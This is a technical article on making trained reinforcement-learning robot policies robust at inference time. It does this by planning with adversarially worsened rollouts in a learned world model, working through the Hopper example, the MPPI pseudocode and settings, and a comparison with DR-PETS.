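# Making trained reinforcement learning policies robust at inference time with adversarial rollouts in a learned world model

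## Trained policies, changed environments and worst-case planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents that control robots usually learn in a simulator, which only imitates the place where the robot will work. The real robot may carry a load, wear out a joint or walk on a wet floor. Robust reinforcement learning studies how an agent can keep performing when the physics differ from those it learned under.

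One recent approach changes how a trained agent picks its actions but leaves its neural networks unchanged. At every step, the agent plans ahead inside a learned model of its environment while an adversary makes the model's predictions worse for the agent, up to a set limit. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) call this post-hoc robustness in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* because it is applied after training.

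### A hopper with a heavier torso

A standard test case is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Three hinges connect its torso, thigh, leg and foot. According to the *Hopper* documentation in Gymnasium, a library of test environments, the agent receives eleven numbers, namely the robot's height, the angles of the torso and joints, and the matching velocities. Every 0.008 seconds, it outputs three torques, one per hinge. The reward for each step is one point for staying upright plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends after 1,000 steps (eight seconds of simulated time) or as soon as the robot falls. By default, the robot counts as fallen if its top drops below 0.7 metres or its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about eleven degrees. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library that uses a newer version of the task,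 reports about −20 points per episode for a random policy and about 3,234 for an expert.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained separate Hopper policies at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 and tested each across a range of masses. Even when the mass differed only slightly from the one used in training, the policy made the robot fall over when it tried to move forward. The same torque lifts a heavier torso a little less, so the next step begins from a posture that was rare in training, and the eleven-degree tilt limit leaves little room for such errors to add up.

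How much performance a policy loses when the physics change depends on the robot and the task. In *RoboAda* (2026), a frozen robot policy succeeded in 97.5% of trials under its usual physics and in 38.3% on average across five conditions with extra joint friction, faulty gravity compensation or both. In *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* (2026), a 30% heavier torso lowered the Hopper's performance but barely affected a simulated walker.

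### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In the Hopper, the state $s$ is the eleven numbers that describe the robot at one moment, and the action $a$ is the three torques. The reward $r$ is the score for one step. The transition $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. In modern systems it is a neural network.

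The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad 0\le\gamma<1 .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, which is less than a second for the Hopper, counts for about 37% of an immediate one. (Benchmark scores such as the 3,234 above are undiscounted sums.) The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. The value is high when the Hopper is upright and moving, and low once it has begun to topple, even if the reward at that step is still good.

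In this scheme, torso mass directly affects only the transition. The nominal environment is the one the agent trained in, with transition $\bar P$. An environment perturbation replaces $\bar P$ with another transition by altering a mass, a friction coefficient, the damping of a joint or a gear ratio, and leaves the states, actions and reward rule unchanged. The value function also changes, because the same policy has a different value under different physics. Grand-Clément (2026) therefore writes it with two superscripts, $v^{\pi,P}$, in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A trained agent's value network estimates the nominal value function, $v^{\pi,\bar P}$.

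### Learning a world model and training inside it

A model-free method learns the policy directly from experience. A model-based method also learns a world model, written $p_\theta(s',r \mid s,a)$, which predicts the next state and often the reward. The model is trained by ordinary supervised learning. The agent acts, records what followed, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under the model. The model can then take its own predictions as input to predict further ahead, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. A rollout uses no time on the robot, but each small error becomes part of the input for the next step, so long rollouts drift away from what would really happen.

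*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) addresses that weakness with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses the model only for short rollouts and starts each one from a state the agent visited in the real environment. Training repeats the same steps. The agent acts in the environment, stores the transitions and refits the world model to everything stored. It then draws stored states at random and runs the current policy from each of them inside the model for $k$ steps. Finally, it improves the policy on the resulting synthetic data with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that trains a policy network alongside a network that estimates values.

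The world model in MBPO is an ensemble of seven networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data. Each network predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the algorithm picks one network at random for every predicted step. The spread captures noise in the environment, while differences between the networks reflect a shortage of data. Without the ensemble, a policy could learn to exploit a single network's mistakes where data is short. On the Hopper, $k$ grew from 1 to 15 during training, and the agent needed the equivalent of about 14 minutes of simulated time. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million. Practice has moved towards heavy use of the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that synthetic transitions often outnumber real ones by a factor of roughly 5 to 20 once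 the model is trusted to some degree, with the real ones kept to counter the model's bias.

MBPO trains a policy, a value estimate and a world model. Normally only the policy is deployed, but the value estimate and world model are enough to plan with.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) means planning a short way ahead, acting once, and planning again. With a learned model and a trained policy it goes roughly like this:

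1. Read the current state.
2. Propose many short sequences of actions, for example by adding random variation to what the trained policy would do.
3. Roll each sequence out in the world model and add up the predicted rewards. Add the learned value of the last predicted state, which stands for everything beyond the end of the plan.
4. Shift the proposals towards the sequences that scored best, and repeat the scoring a few times.
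5. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, throw the rest away, and return to step 1 with the state that actually followed.

Planning of this kind does not require a policy, though a trained one gives the search a good place to start. PETS, an earlier method that Janner and colleagues used for comparison, chooses its actions by planning alone.

MPC stays on course by discarding most of each plan and replanning from the robot's current state. If the Hopper lands lower than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the lower position. But replanning does not correct the model. If the torso is heavier, the planner starts from the robot's actual position but still predicts its next movement as if the torso were light. A plan that barely keeps the robot upright in the model may therefore let the real one fall.

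### Planning for the worst case

The remedy that robust reinforcement learning offers is to stop relying on a single transition model. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, a collection of transition models that might turn out to be true, usually all those within some distance of the nominal one. That distance is the radius of the set. The aim of a robust Markov decision process is then

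$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big].$$

In the inner problem, an imagined adversary searches $\mathcal P$ for the transition model that gives a fixed policy its lowest expected return. In the outer problem, the agent looks for the policy whose lowest expected return is highest. The game is zero-sum because the agent tries to raise the same expected return that the adversary tries to lower. The adversary is a way to compute a guarantee, not an assumption that the world is hostile. If the true dynamics lie anywhere in $\mathcal P$, the policy's expected return is at least the worst-case value.

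Grand-Clément gives a small example of how much return an agent can lose by planning for such a guarantee. From a starting state, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set holds two transition models, which differ only in which action is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the good action would collect about 4.74. An agent that always picks the same action is guaranteed nothing, since the adversary can make it the wrong one. Tossing a coin every time guarantees an expected return of about 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only for its first choice, sees which state it reaches and then sticks with the good action is guaranteed about 4.29 in expectation. A single observation of the real transition therefore recovers most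 of the return lost to caution here.

The worst case is harder to compute in the Hopper, but it can still be interpreted. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, trained a second network to shift the predictions of an MBPO world model towards low value while keeping them close to the originals. Its three largest changes made the torso rotate faster and the thigh and leg joints move more slowly. Forward speed also fell. Together, these changes describe a robot that falls more easily and is less able to catch itself, though Herremans and colleagues wanted to examine this further before drawing a firm conclusion.

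Most of the theory also assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses the transition at each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. Grand-Clément shows that without an assumption of this kind, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known.

### Changed physics and falsified observations

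"Adversarial" can also refer to attacks on a policy's observations. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates these from alterations of the dynamics. A falsified sensor reading leaves the robot's true state unchanged and does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a change in the dynamics alters the next state, and with it the rest of the run, whatever the policy decides. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have world models by attacking their observations, adding small disturbances to their camera images. Post-hoc robustness, as Herremans and colleagues use the term, covers only environment perturbations.

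An adversary inside a rollout shifts the next state that the model predicts, which represents physics that carry the robot somewhere worse. It is easy to confuse with an adversary that perturbs observations, because both shift states, but here the agent still observes its state correctly. Schott and colleagues likewise classify disturbances of the next state as alterations of the transition function.

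### Where protection can enter

Methods can protect an agent against changed physics during policy training, while the trained agent plans its next action, or after deployment by updating its networks.

The oldest and most common of these approaches is to make the policy robust during training. Domain randomization varies properties such as mass and friction from one training run to the next, aiming for good average performance across many versions of the robot. Adversarial training aims instead for good performance in the bad cases. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) let a second network push on the Hopper's foot, rewarded it when the policy failed, and trained the two in alternation.

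Updating after deployment takes the opposite course and waits to see what the new physics are. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), walking policies for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots learn on flat ground, then meet a heavier torso, a weighted calf, a slippery floor or rough terrain, and take one small learning step every 128 steps of walking. *Fast Plasticity Recalibrates a Frozen World Model* applies quick corrections to the world model instead. Its Hopper with the 30% heavier torso scored 243 when frozen, and 288 or 296 with two versions of the correction. (Those scores are on a different scale from Gymnasium's.)

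A trained agent can plan at inference, while it acts, without further training or data from the changed environment. It runs model predictive control (MPC) in the world model it already has, with the adversary included in the rollouts. Proponents give three reasons for adding the protection at inference.

One advantage of adversarial rollouts in a learned world model at inference time is that nobody has to alter a simulator. Domain randomization requires a simulator with adjustable parameters, and Pinto and colleagues' adversary has to be able to push on the simulated body. Some other methods must draw several next states from the same state and action, which a physical robot cannot provide. A learned world model allows all of this. The 2024 method of Herremans and colleagues has the same advantage even though its adversary works in the world model during training, so the advantage comes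 from the learned model as much as from running the adversary at inference time.

Another reason is that adversarial training can go wrong. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large adversarial forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can prevent the agent from ever achieving the task. Training in the nominal environment without an adversary avoids these risks and keeps the agent's nominal skill intact in its networks.

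The last reason to add robustness at inference is that the robot's level of caution can be changed without retraining the policy. Robust training fixes that level before the policy exists. At inference, it depends on the radius of the uncertainty set, which is a setting in the planner. An operator can increase the radius before the robot carries unknown loads and reduce it when the robot returns to the laboratory.

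## How adversarial rollouts change a trained agent's actions

Herremans and colleagues' method has few new parts. Most of the work of implementing it is connecting the trained networks, an existing planning routine and the adversary, and choosing a few settings.

### The frozen networks

Training uses standard MBPO in the nominal environment, with no adversary. The planner then uses the trained agent's policy $\pi_\psi$, nominal value function $V_\psi$ and ensemble of world models $p_{\theta_1}, p_{\theta_2}, \dots$, where $\psi$ and $\theta$ denote network parameters.

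The value function takes a little extra work. In the MBPO of Janner and colleagues, soft actor-critic estimates $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The adversary needs the value of a state with no action attached, which is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

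An approximation that needs little compute evaluates $Q$ once, at the policy's average action. The result depends on the state both directly and through that action, so code that differentiates it should account for both.

### Proposing action sequences

The planning routine is a version of model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015) introduced in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*. They designed it to sample many trajectories in parallel on a graphics processor. MPPI plans by averaging the sampled control sequences, giving more weight to those with lower cost (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022, *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies*). After sending the first control to the robot, it centres the next samples on the rest of the average.

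MPPI needs a score for each sequence but no derivatives of the model or the reward, so it works with any model that can run forwards, including one that contains an adversary. The adversary is the only part of the procedure that uses gradients.

Herremans and colleagues ported their planner from the code for *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), an agent that learns a world model and plans with it at every step. The planning scheme comes from an earlier version, TD-MPC, which Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) presented in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. The planner represents each future action as a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ at step $k$. A 40-step plan for the Hopper, which has three torques, therefore has 120 means and 120 spreads. In each iteration, the planner draws random action sequences from these distributions and scores them.

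The planner generates some of its candidate action sequences by running the trained policy forward in the world model from the current state. In TD-MPC2, 24 of the 512 candidates come from the policy. The planner discards policy sequences that score poorly and moves its plan towards those that score well. It also uses its previous plan, shifted forward by one step, as the starting mean. It resets the spread to a large value each time so that the search does not settle too early on the previous plan.

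The TD-MPC2 and MBPO settings differ in what the world model predicts, and this affects the adversary. TD-MPC2 predicts in a latent space, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the observation and that have no fixed physical meaning. MBPO's world models predict the state itself, so when the adversary shifts a predicted Hopper state, it changes heights, angles and velocities, and a person can see what it did.

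### Scoring a sequence under the adversary

To score a candidate, the planner rolls it out in the world model and lets the adversary shift every predicted state before the next prediction. Herremans and colleagues define the resulting value by recursion:

$$V^{\text{rollout}}_k(s_k)=r\big(s_k,\pi(s_k)\big)+\gamma\,V^{\text{rollout}}_{k+1}(s_{k+1}),\qquad k=0,\dots,N-1,$$

where the next state comes from the worst transition in the uncertainty set,

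$$s_{k+1}\sim\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s_k,a_k)}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

and the recursion ends with $V^{\text{rollout}}_N(s_N)=V^{\pi}(s_N)$. The number $N$ is the depth of the rollout. For a candidate sequence $a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}$ the score works out as

$$\phi=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{N}V_\psi(s_N).$$

Each step's reward depends on the state before that step's shift, so the adversary cannot affect the first reward. It can lower only the later rewards and the terminal value, or just the terminal value when $N=1$.

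The adversary also looks only one step ahead. At each step it picks the shift that most lowers the nominal value of the next state, rather than searching for the series of shifts that would ruin the whole plan. It relies on the nominal value function because the agent never learned a robust one. How this affects any guarantee is a theoretical question.

In the recursion, the action $\pi(s_k)$ depends on the shifted state, so the policy can try to correct the Hopper when it starts to tip. The MPPI planner instead draws its random action sequences before the rollout starts, so over 40 steps the simulated Hopper takes 40 shifts in the bad direction without adjusting its torques in response. The real robot replans at every step, so these scores underestimate how well it would do, and the underestimate grows with the length of the plan.

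### Shifting a predicted state

Suppose the world model predicts the next state $\bar s'$. The adversary looks for a shift $\delta$ that lowers $V_\psi(\bar s'+\delta)$ as much as possible while keeping the length of $\delta$ at or below the radius $r$. The allowed shifts form an L2 ball, that is, all points within straight-line distance $r$ of the prediction. (The ball follows from an uncertainty set based on optimal transport, which limits how far the next state may move rather than how much its probabilities may change.)

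The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD). Each iteration takes a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction in which the value falls fastest:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{Proj}_{r}\!\left(\delta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V_\psi(\bar s'+\delta)}{\lVert\nabla V_\psi(\bar s'+\delta)\rVert_2}\right).$$

Dividing by the length of the gradient makes every step equally long, however steep the value function is. The projection then pulls the shift back if it has left the ball:

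$$\mathrm{Proj}_{r}(\delta)=\delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{r}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

Suppose a state has two numbers and the gradient of the value is $(3,4)$ throughout the neighbourhood. The gradient's length is 5, so the normalized gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$. Let the step size be 0.05 and the radius 0.06. The first step shifts the state by $(-0.03,-0.04)$. This shift has length 0.05, which is within the radius, so the projection doesn't change it. The second step brings the total shift to $(-0.06,-0.08)$, which has length 0.1, so the projection scales it by 0.6 to $(-0.036,-0.048)$. A third step would leave the ball in the same direction, and the projection would return the state to the same point.

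Herremans and colleagues found that one to three iterations always sufficed, and the example suggests why. If the gradient's direction barely changes within the ball, the worst point lies on the boundary straight downhill, and a single step at least as long as the radius reaches it. More steps help only where the value function curves. Herremans and colleagues do not report the step size $\alpha$. The adversary can reach the boundary only if $\alpha$ times the number of iterations is at least $r$. Otherwise, the real limit is smaller than the stated one.

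The published equations give the radius as $r^2$, both in the projection and in the condition on $\delta$, but the experiments report values of $r$. If the radius were $r^2$, the Hopper setting $r=0.06$ would give a ball of radius 0.0036, about a seventeenth of the size. The paper lists 0.06 as the size of the L2 disturbance, which suggests that $r$ itself is the radius, and the formulas above follow that reading. The equation for $\delta$ also evaluates the gradient at $s'+\delta$, although $s'$ is defined as the state that already includes the shift, so code should add $\delta$ only once.

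### Ending a rollout early

A shifted state may be one that the world model never saw in training, and so may a state that the planner reaches by trying unusual actions. To keep plans from resting on invented physics, the planner stops a rollout when the ensemble members disagree too much. The measure is the largest distance between any two members' predictions:

$$\mathrm{epistemic}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\big\lVert p_{\theta_i}(s,a)-p_{\theta_j}(s,a)\big\rVert_2 .$$

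If this exceeds a threshold $h$, the rollout ends.

Both the measure and the threshold come from *MOReL* (2020), an algorithm for learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. *MOReL* sends every state and action above the threshold to an artificial state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a fixed penalty at each step, so the policy learns to keep to familiar states and actions. Truncation is milder because it only stops the planner from using the world model any further, without adding a penalty.

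Herremans and colleagues do not specify what should replace the missing steps. By analogy with the end of a full rollout, the obvious choice is the nominal value of the last state before the disputed prediction. Adding nothing would distort the scores in opposite directions on their two tasks. The Hopper earns positive rewards, so leaving out the value would make an unfamiliar plan's score much lower. Reacher, a simulated arm, loses more reward the farther its tip is from a target, so its values are negative and leaving one out would raise the score.

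A Hopper rollout that ends after three steps undergoes three adversarial shifts, while one that runs to the end undergoes 40. The shorter rollout avoids most of the pessimism, so a plan that heads straight for unfamiliar states can outscore an equally good plan that stays in familiar ones. *MOReL*'s fixed penalty discourages such plans.

When the Hopper falls, the episode ends, and Herremans and colleagues point out that the value of that final state is zero by construction. A rollout that reaches such a state should stop there and add nothing more to its return.

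### Averaging the best sequences

Once every candidate has a score, the planner keeps the best few, known as elites (64 in TD-MPC2), and discards the others. It gives elite $i$, with score $\phi_i$, the weight

$$w_i=\exp\big(\tau(\phi_i-\phi_{\max})\big)$$

and computes a new mean and spread for each step of the plan:

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(a^{(i)}-\mu)^2}{\sum_i w_i}} .$$

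TD-MPC2 keeps the standard deviation between 0.05 and 2 so that the search doesn't become too narrow or too wide. The next iteration samples action sequences from the updated distributions.

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature, which is easy to misread because its effect differs between formulas. TD-MPC multiplies the scores by $\tau$, so a higher temperature concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring candidates. In the version of MPPI that Asmar and colleagues describe, the corresponding constant divides the costs, so a higher value spreads the weight more evenly.

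Subtracting the best score $\phi_{\max}$ prevents overflow without changing the averages. Asmar and colleagues do the equivalent by shifting the costs so that the lowest is zero. In Hopper, for example, a well-trained agent earns about three points per step, so a typical score is near 300 at a discount factor of 0.99. With TD-MPC2's temperature of 0.5, the weight without the subtraction would be $e^{150}$, but single-precision arithmetic overflows at about $e^{88}$.

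After the last iteration, the robot carries out the first action. In TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, the planner draws that action at random from the final bell curve, which helps the agent explore during training, but a trained agent doesn't need to explore. The MPPI planner in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.planners.mppi*, a public implementation in the TD-MPC style, returns the mean instead. It is useful for checking the weighted average, though it lacks the policy's suggestions and restarts from a mean of zero at every control step.

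### The procedure in pseudocode

Lines marked "assumed" fill in details that Herremans and colleagues leave open.

```
FROZEN:    policy π, value function V, world models p_1 ... p_B
SETTINGS:  depth N, radius r, threshold h, planning iterations J
           PGD iterations M, PGD step size α          (α assumed)
           K random and K_π policy sequences          (assumed)
           E elites, temperature τ, σ_min, σ_max      (assumed)

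WORSEN(s_pred):
    δ = 0
    repeat M times:
        g = gradient of V at (s_pred + δ)
        δ = δ - α * g / max(‖g‖, tiny)
        δ = δ * min(1, r / max(‖δ‖, tiny))
    return s_pred + δ

SCORE(s, a_0 ... a_{N-1}):
    total = 0
    for k = 0 ... N-1:
        d = largest ‖p_i(s, a_k) - p_j(s, a_k)‖ over all pairs i, j
        if d > h:
            return total + γ^k * V(s)                 (assumed)
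        pick one ensemble member p_i at random        (assumed)
        s_pred, reward = p_i(s, a_k)
        total = total + γ^k * reward
        s = WORSEN(s_pred)
        if the episode ends in s:
            return total                              (assumed)
    return total + γ^N * V(s)

ACT(s):
    μ = previous plan, moved forward one step   (zeros at the start)
    σ = σ_max
    P = K_π sequences from running π in the world model from s
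    repeat J times:
        A = P plus K sequences drawn from Normal(μ, σ²)
        clip every action in A to the allowed range
        φ = SCORE(s, a) for every sequence a in A
        keep the E sequences with the highest φ
        w = exp(τ * (φ - max φ))
        μ, σ = weighted mean and spread of the kept sequences
        clip σ to [σ_min, σ_max]
    store μ as the plan and carry out its first action
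```

The robot calls `ACT` once per control step. The code picks one ensemble member at random for each prediction, as MBPO does in training. Averaging the members' predictions instead would make the scores less noisy. Without the call to `WORSEN`, the same code performs ordinary model predictive control, which Herremans and colleagues use as a comparison to measure how much the adversary contributes.

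### A penalty on steep value

Adversarial rollouts make every candidate action look worse, but they can change the robot's choice because they affect some candidates more than others.

Over a small enough distance, any smooth function is nearly a straight slope. The furthest a shift of length $r$ can take the value down such a slope is $r$ times the length of the gradient:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le r}V_\psi(\bar s'+\delta)\;\approx\;V_\psi(\bar s')-r\,\lVert\nabla V_\psi(\bar s')\rVert_2 .$$

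In the example with gradient $(3,4)$, the shift $(-0.036,-0.048)$ lowers the value by $3\times0.036+4\times0.048=0.3$, which equals the shift's length times the gradient's length, $0.06\times5$. To a first approximation, the adversary therefore lowers a state's value in proportion to how fast that value would fall if the prediction were slightly wrong.

Suppose the agent has two actions with the same immediate reward. The first leads to a predicted state worth 10.0, where the gradient has length 5. The second leads to a state worth 9.9, where the gradient has length 1. An ordinary planner prefers the first. With an adversary of radius 0.06, the first drops to 9.7 and the second only to 9.84, so the agent chooses the second. The two tie at a radius of 0.025, and below that the first action still wins. The ambiguity between $r$ and $r^2$ therefore affects which action the agent chooses. If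 the radius were $r^2 = 0.0036$, the scores would be about 9.98 and 9.90, and the agent would choose the first action, as it would without an adversary.

MPPI weights the elite action sequences by their scores instead of picking only the best one. If these were the only two elites, a temperature of 0.5 would give the second action about 52% of the weight and the first about 48%. The plan moves towards the safer action gradually, as MPPI repeatedly samples sequences and keeps only the elites. At the same temperature, a lead of ten points would give one sequence roughly 150 times the weight of the other.

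For the Hopper, a steep state is one where a little more tilt or a little less height would greatly reduce future reward. Leaning far forward may be the fastest way to travel, but it puts the robot near the angle at which the episode ends. The penalty favours plans that leave some margin. It does so without information about what will go wrong, since neither the value function nor the world model includes heavier torsos or slippery floors. If every available action leads to equally steep states, all the scores fall by the same amount and the choice does not change.

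The penalty also depends on units. A change of one radian, one metre or one metre per second counts as the same distance in the ball unless the programmer rescales the state first. If the adversary used its whole Hopper allowance of 0.06 on the torso angle, it would tilt the robot by 3.4 degrees in a single step of 0.008 seconds. That is nearly a third of the margin before the episode ends, and it amounts to an extra rotation speed of 7.5 radians per second. The same allowance used on forward speed would slow the robot by 6 centimetres per second, a far milder disturbance. The projection limits only the distance, so the shifted state may contain an angle and a velocity that don't agree, or may be one that no change of mass or friction could have produced.

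The linear approximation is least accurate where the value function curves sharply. When the agent is close to falling, the value can drop much faster than the gradient at the predicted state implies. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can find some of that extra loss.

Penalties add up over longer rollouts. If the gradient had length 5 at all 40 predicted states, and each shift carried through fully to the score, the total deduction at a discount factor of 0.99 would be about 9.8 points instead of 0.3. Real deductions will differ, because the value of the fixed action sequence can have different gradients from the nominal value function. But a deeper rollout still gives a more pessimistic estimate, as Herremans and colleagues describe.

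### The settings

The two tasks ended up with very different settings. The last column gives the defaults of TD-MPC2, the source of the planning code.

| Setting | Hopper | Reacher | TD-MPC2 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout depth $N$ | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Radius $r$ | 0.06 | 0.3 | no adversary |
| Disagreement threshold $h$ | 5.0 | 0.05 | no truncation |
| Planning iterations per control step | 7 | 7 | 6 (8 for robots with 20 or more action dimensions) |

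A depth of 40 is unusual for planners of this family. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses a depth of 3 with eight iterations, and *DPMPC* (November 2026) also uses a depth of 3, adopting TD-MPC2's planner settings without further tuning. These agents plan only a few steps ahead and use the value function to estimate the return beyond that, because long plans take more computation and the model's errors accumulate. Herremans and colleagues have a reason to plan further ahead that the others lack, since each extra step lets the adversary apply another shift. Still, 40 steps cover only 0.32 seconds in the Hopper task.

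The extra depth multiplies the computation. They don't report the number of candidate sequences, but they also report no changes to the planning code beyond their own additions, so TD-MPC2's 512 is a reasonable guess. With 512 sequences, choosing one Hopper action takes up to $512\times40\times7=143{,}360$ predicted transitions, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2 at its defaults. The disagreement test needs all seven of MBPO's networks for each transition, which brings the total to about a million network evaluations, plus the adversary's gradients. A graphics processor can handle the 512 sequences in parallel, but the steps of a rollout and the seven planning iterations must run in order because each depends on the one before. That makes 280 predictions in a row, each followed by one to three PGD iterations.

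On the Hopper, a rollout stops when ensemble members differ by more than 5.0. This threshold is over 80 times the distance that the adversary may move the state, so the test can only catch gross failures of the model. On Reacher, the threshold is a sixth of the distance that the adversary may move the state. It would have been hard to guess either robot's settings from the other's.

### Tuning by hand

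Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius $r$ and the threshold $h$ by trial and error. They started with $r=0.01$ and raised it until the agent's performance in the nominal environment collapsed. They then lowered $h$, which ended rollouts sooner, until performance recovered. They repeated these two steps until the agent's robustness stopped improving.

The stated reason for pairing the two settings is that a larger radius pushes rollouts into states where the world model is unreliable, and a lower threshold cuts those rollouts off. That is plausible, but a large radius can also ruin nominal performance by making the agent too cautious, even if the model is accurate everywhere. Lowering the threshold would help in that case too, because a shorter rollout contains fewer adversarial shifts. The tuning procedure therefore does not show which problem a robot has. To find out, an engineer could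 hold the depth fixed and log how often, and at which step, the disagreement test fires.

The plan often stopped changing much after five planning iterations, so Herremans and colleagues used seven to leave some margin. Rollout depth made little difference in Reacher, where five steps were always enough. In Hopper, longer rollouts kept improving robustness until accumulated model error outweighed the benefit. That error exploded beyond a depth of 70, so they settled on 40.

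Raising the radius until nominal performance collapses requires only the nominal environment, but raising it "until no more robustness is gained" requires running the agent under changed physics and measuring its performance. Herremans and colleagues do not state which changes they used for this, or whether they kept them separate from the ones in their final tests. Tuning the radius this way calls for a simulator with adjustable masses and friction, which the planner itself never needs. An engineer without one would have to add weights to the real robot or choose the radius from nominal performance alone.

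## Other planners that guard against a wrong model

Herremans and colleagues use gradient steps to search for harmful predictions, one predicted state at a time. Other planners guard against a wrong model without such a search. Some subtract a penalty from each plan's score, and some plan only with the most pessimistic of several models. Others leave disturbances to a separate controller, or widen their safety margin when their predictions become less accurate. The methods also differ in what they treat as uncertain. For example, a planner that allows for moving obstacles may not allow for changed physics, such as a robot's torso becoming heavier.

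### A penalty in place of an adversary

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) trains several networks to predict the next state. It chooses actions by the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences from a normal distribution, fits a new distribution to the highest-scoring ones and repeats. Each sequence's score is its predicted return, averaged over the networks. *DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues, 2025) keeps this scheme but subtracts a penalty from the score.

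DR-PETS treats the entire model as uncertain. PETS treats its networks as equally likely guesses. In DR-PETS, an imagined adversary may alter every guess, as long as the altered collection stays within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the original. This distance, which comes from optimal transport, measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The planner uses a version that limits the root mean square of the alterations to $\epsilon$, so the adversary can change one network a lot if it leaves the others nearly unchanged.

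The penalty follows in four steps.

1. Duality replaces the limit $\epsilon$ with a price $\lambda$ on each alteration $v_b$. One search over all distributions of models becomes $B$ small searches, one per network:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\min_{v_b}\big[J(\hat f_b+v_b)+\lambda\lVert v_b\rVert^2\big]-\lambda\epsilon^2\Big\}.$$

2. A straight line replaces the return near each network: $J(\hat f_b+v_b)\approx J(\hat f_b)+\langle g_b,v_b\rangle$, where $g_b$ is the gradient of the return with respect to the model.
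3. The worst alteration then points directly against $g_b$. Its length is $\lVert g_b\rVert/(2\lambda)$, and it lowers the bracket by $\lVert g_b\rVert^2/(4\lambda)$.
4. The best price is $\lambda=G/(2\epsilon)$, where $G$ is the root mean square of the gradient lengths.

Putting that price back in gives the score that the planner maximizes:

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}J(\hat f_b)\;-\;\epsilon\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert\nabla_{\hat f_b}J(\hat f_b)\rVert^2}.$$

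Suppose two networks have gradients of length 1 and 7. The root mean square is 5, so at $\epsilon=0.1$ the plan loses 0.5. The adversary moves the first network by 0.02 and the second by 0.14, because the plan's return is more sensitive to the second. The penalty changes with the version of the Wasserstein distance. If no network may move by more than $\epsilon$, the penalty uses the average gradient length and the plan loses 0.4. If only the average movement is limited to $\epsilon$, the penalty uses the largest gradient length and the plan loses 0.7.

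The result looks like the penalty on steep value that adversarial rollouts produce, but here the gradient measures how the return would change if the physics changed, for example if the torso were heavier. Jesawada and colleagues estimate the gradient from sampled rollouts by multiplying the gradient of each transition's log-probability by the reward that follows. They write the gradient with respect to the transition function itself, but code has to compute it with respect to a finite list of numbers, such as the network's weights, and the meaning of $\epsilon$ depends on which numbers the programmer picks. The planner must compute a gradient for every network and every candidate plan, and the paper gives no planning times.

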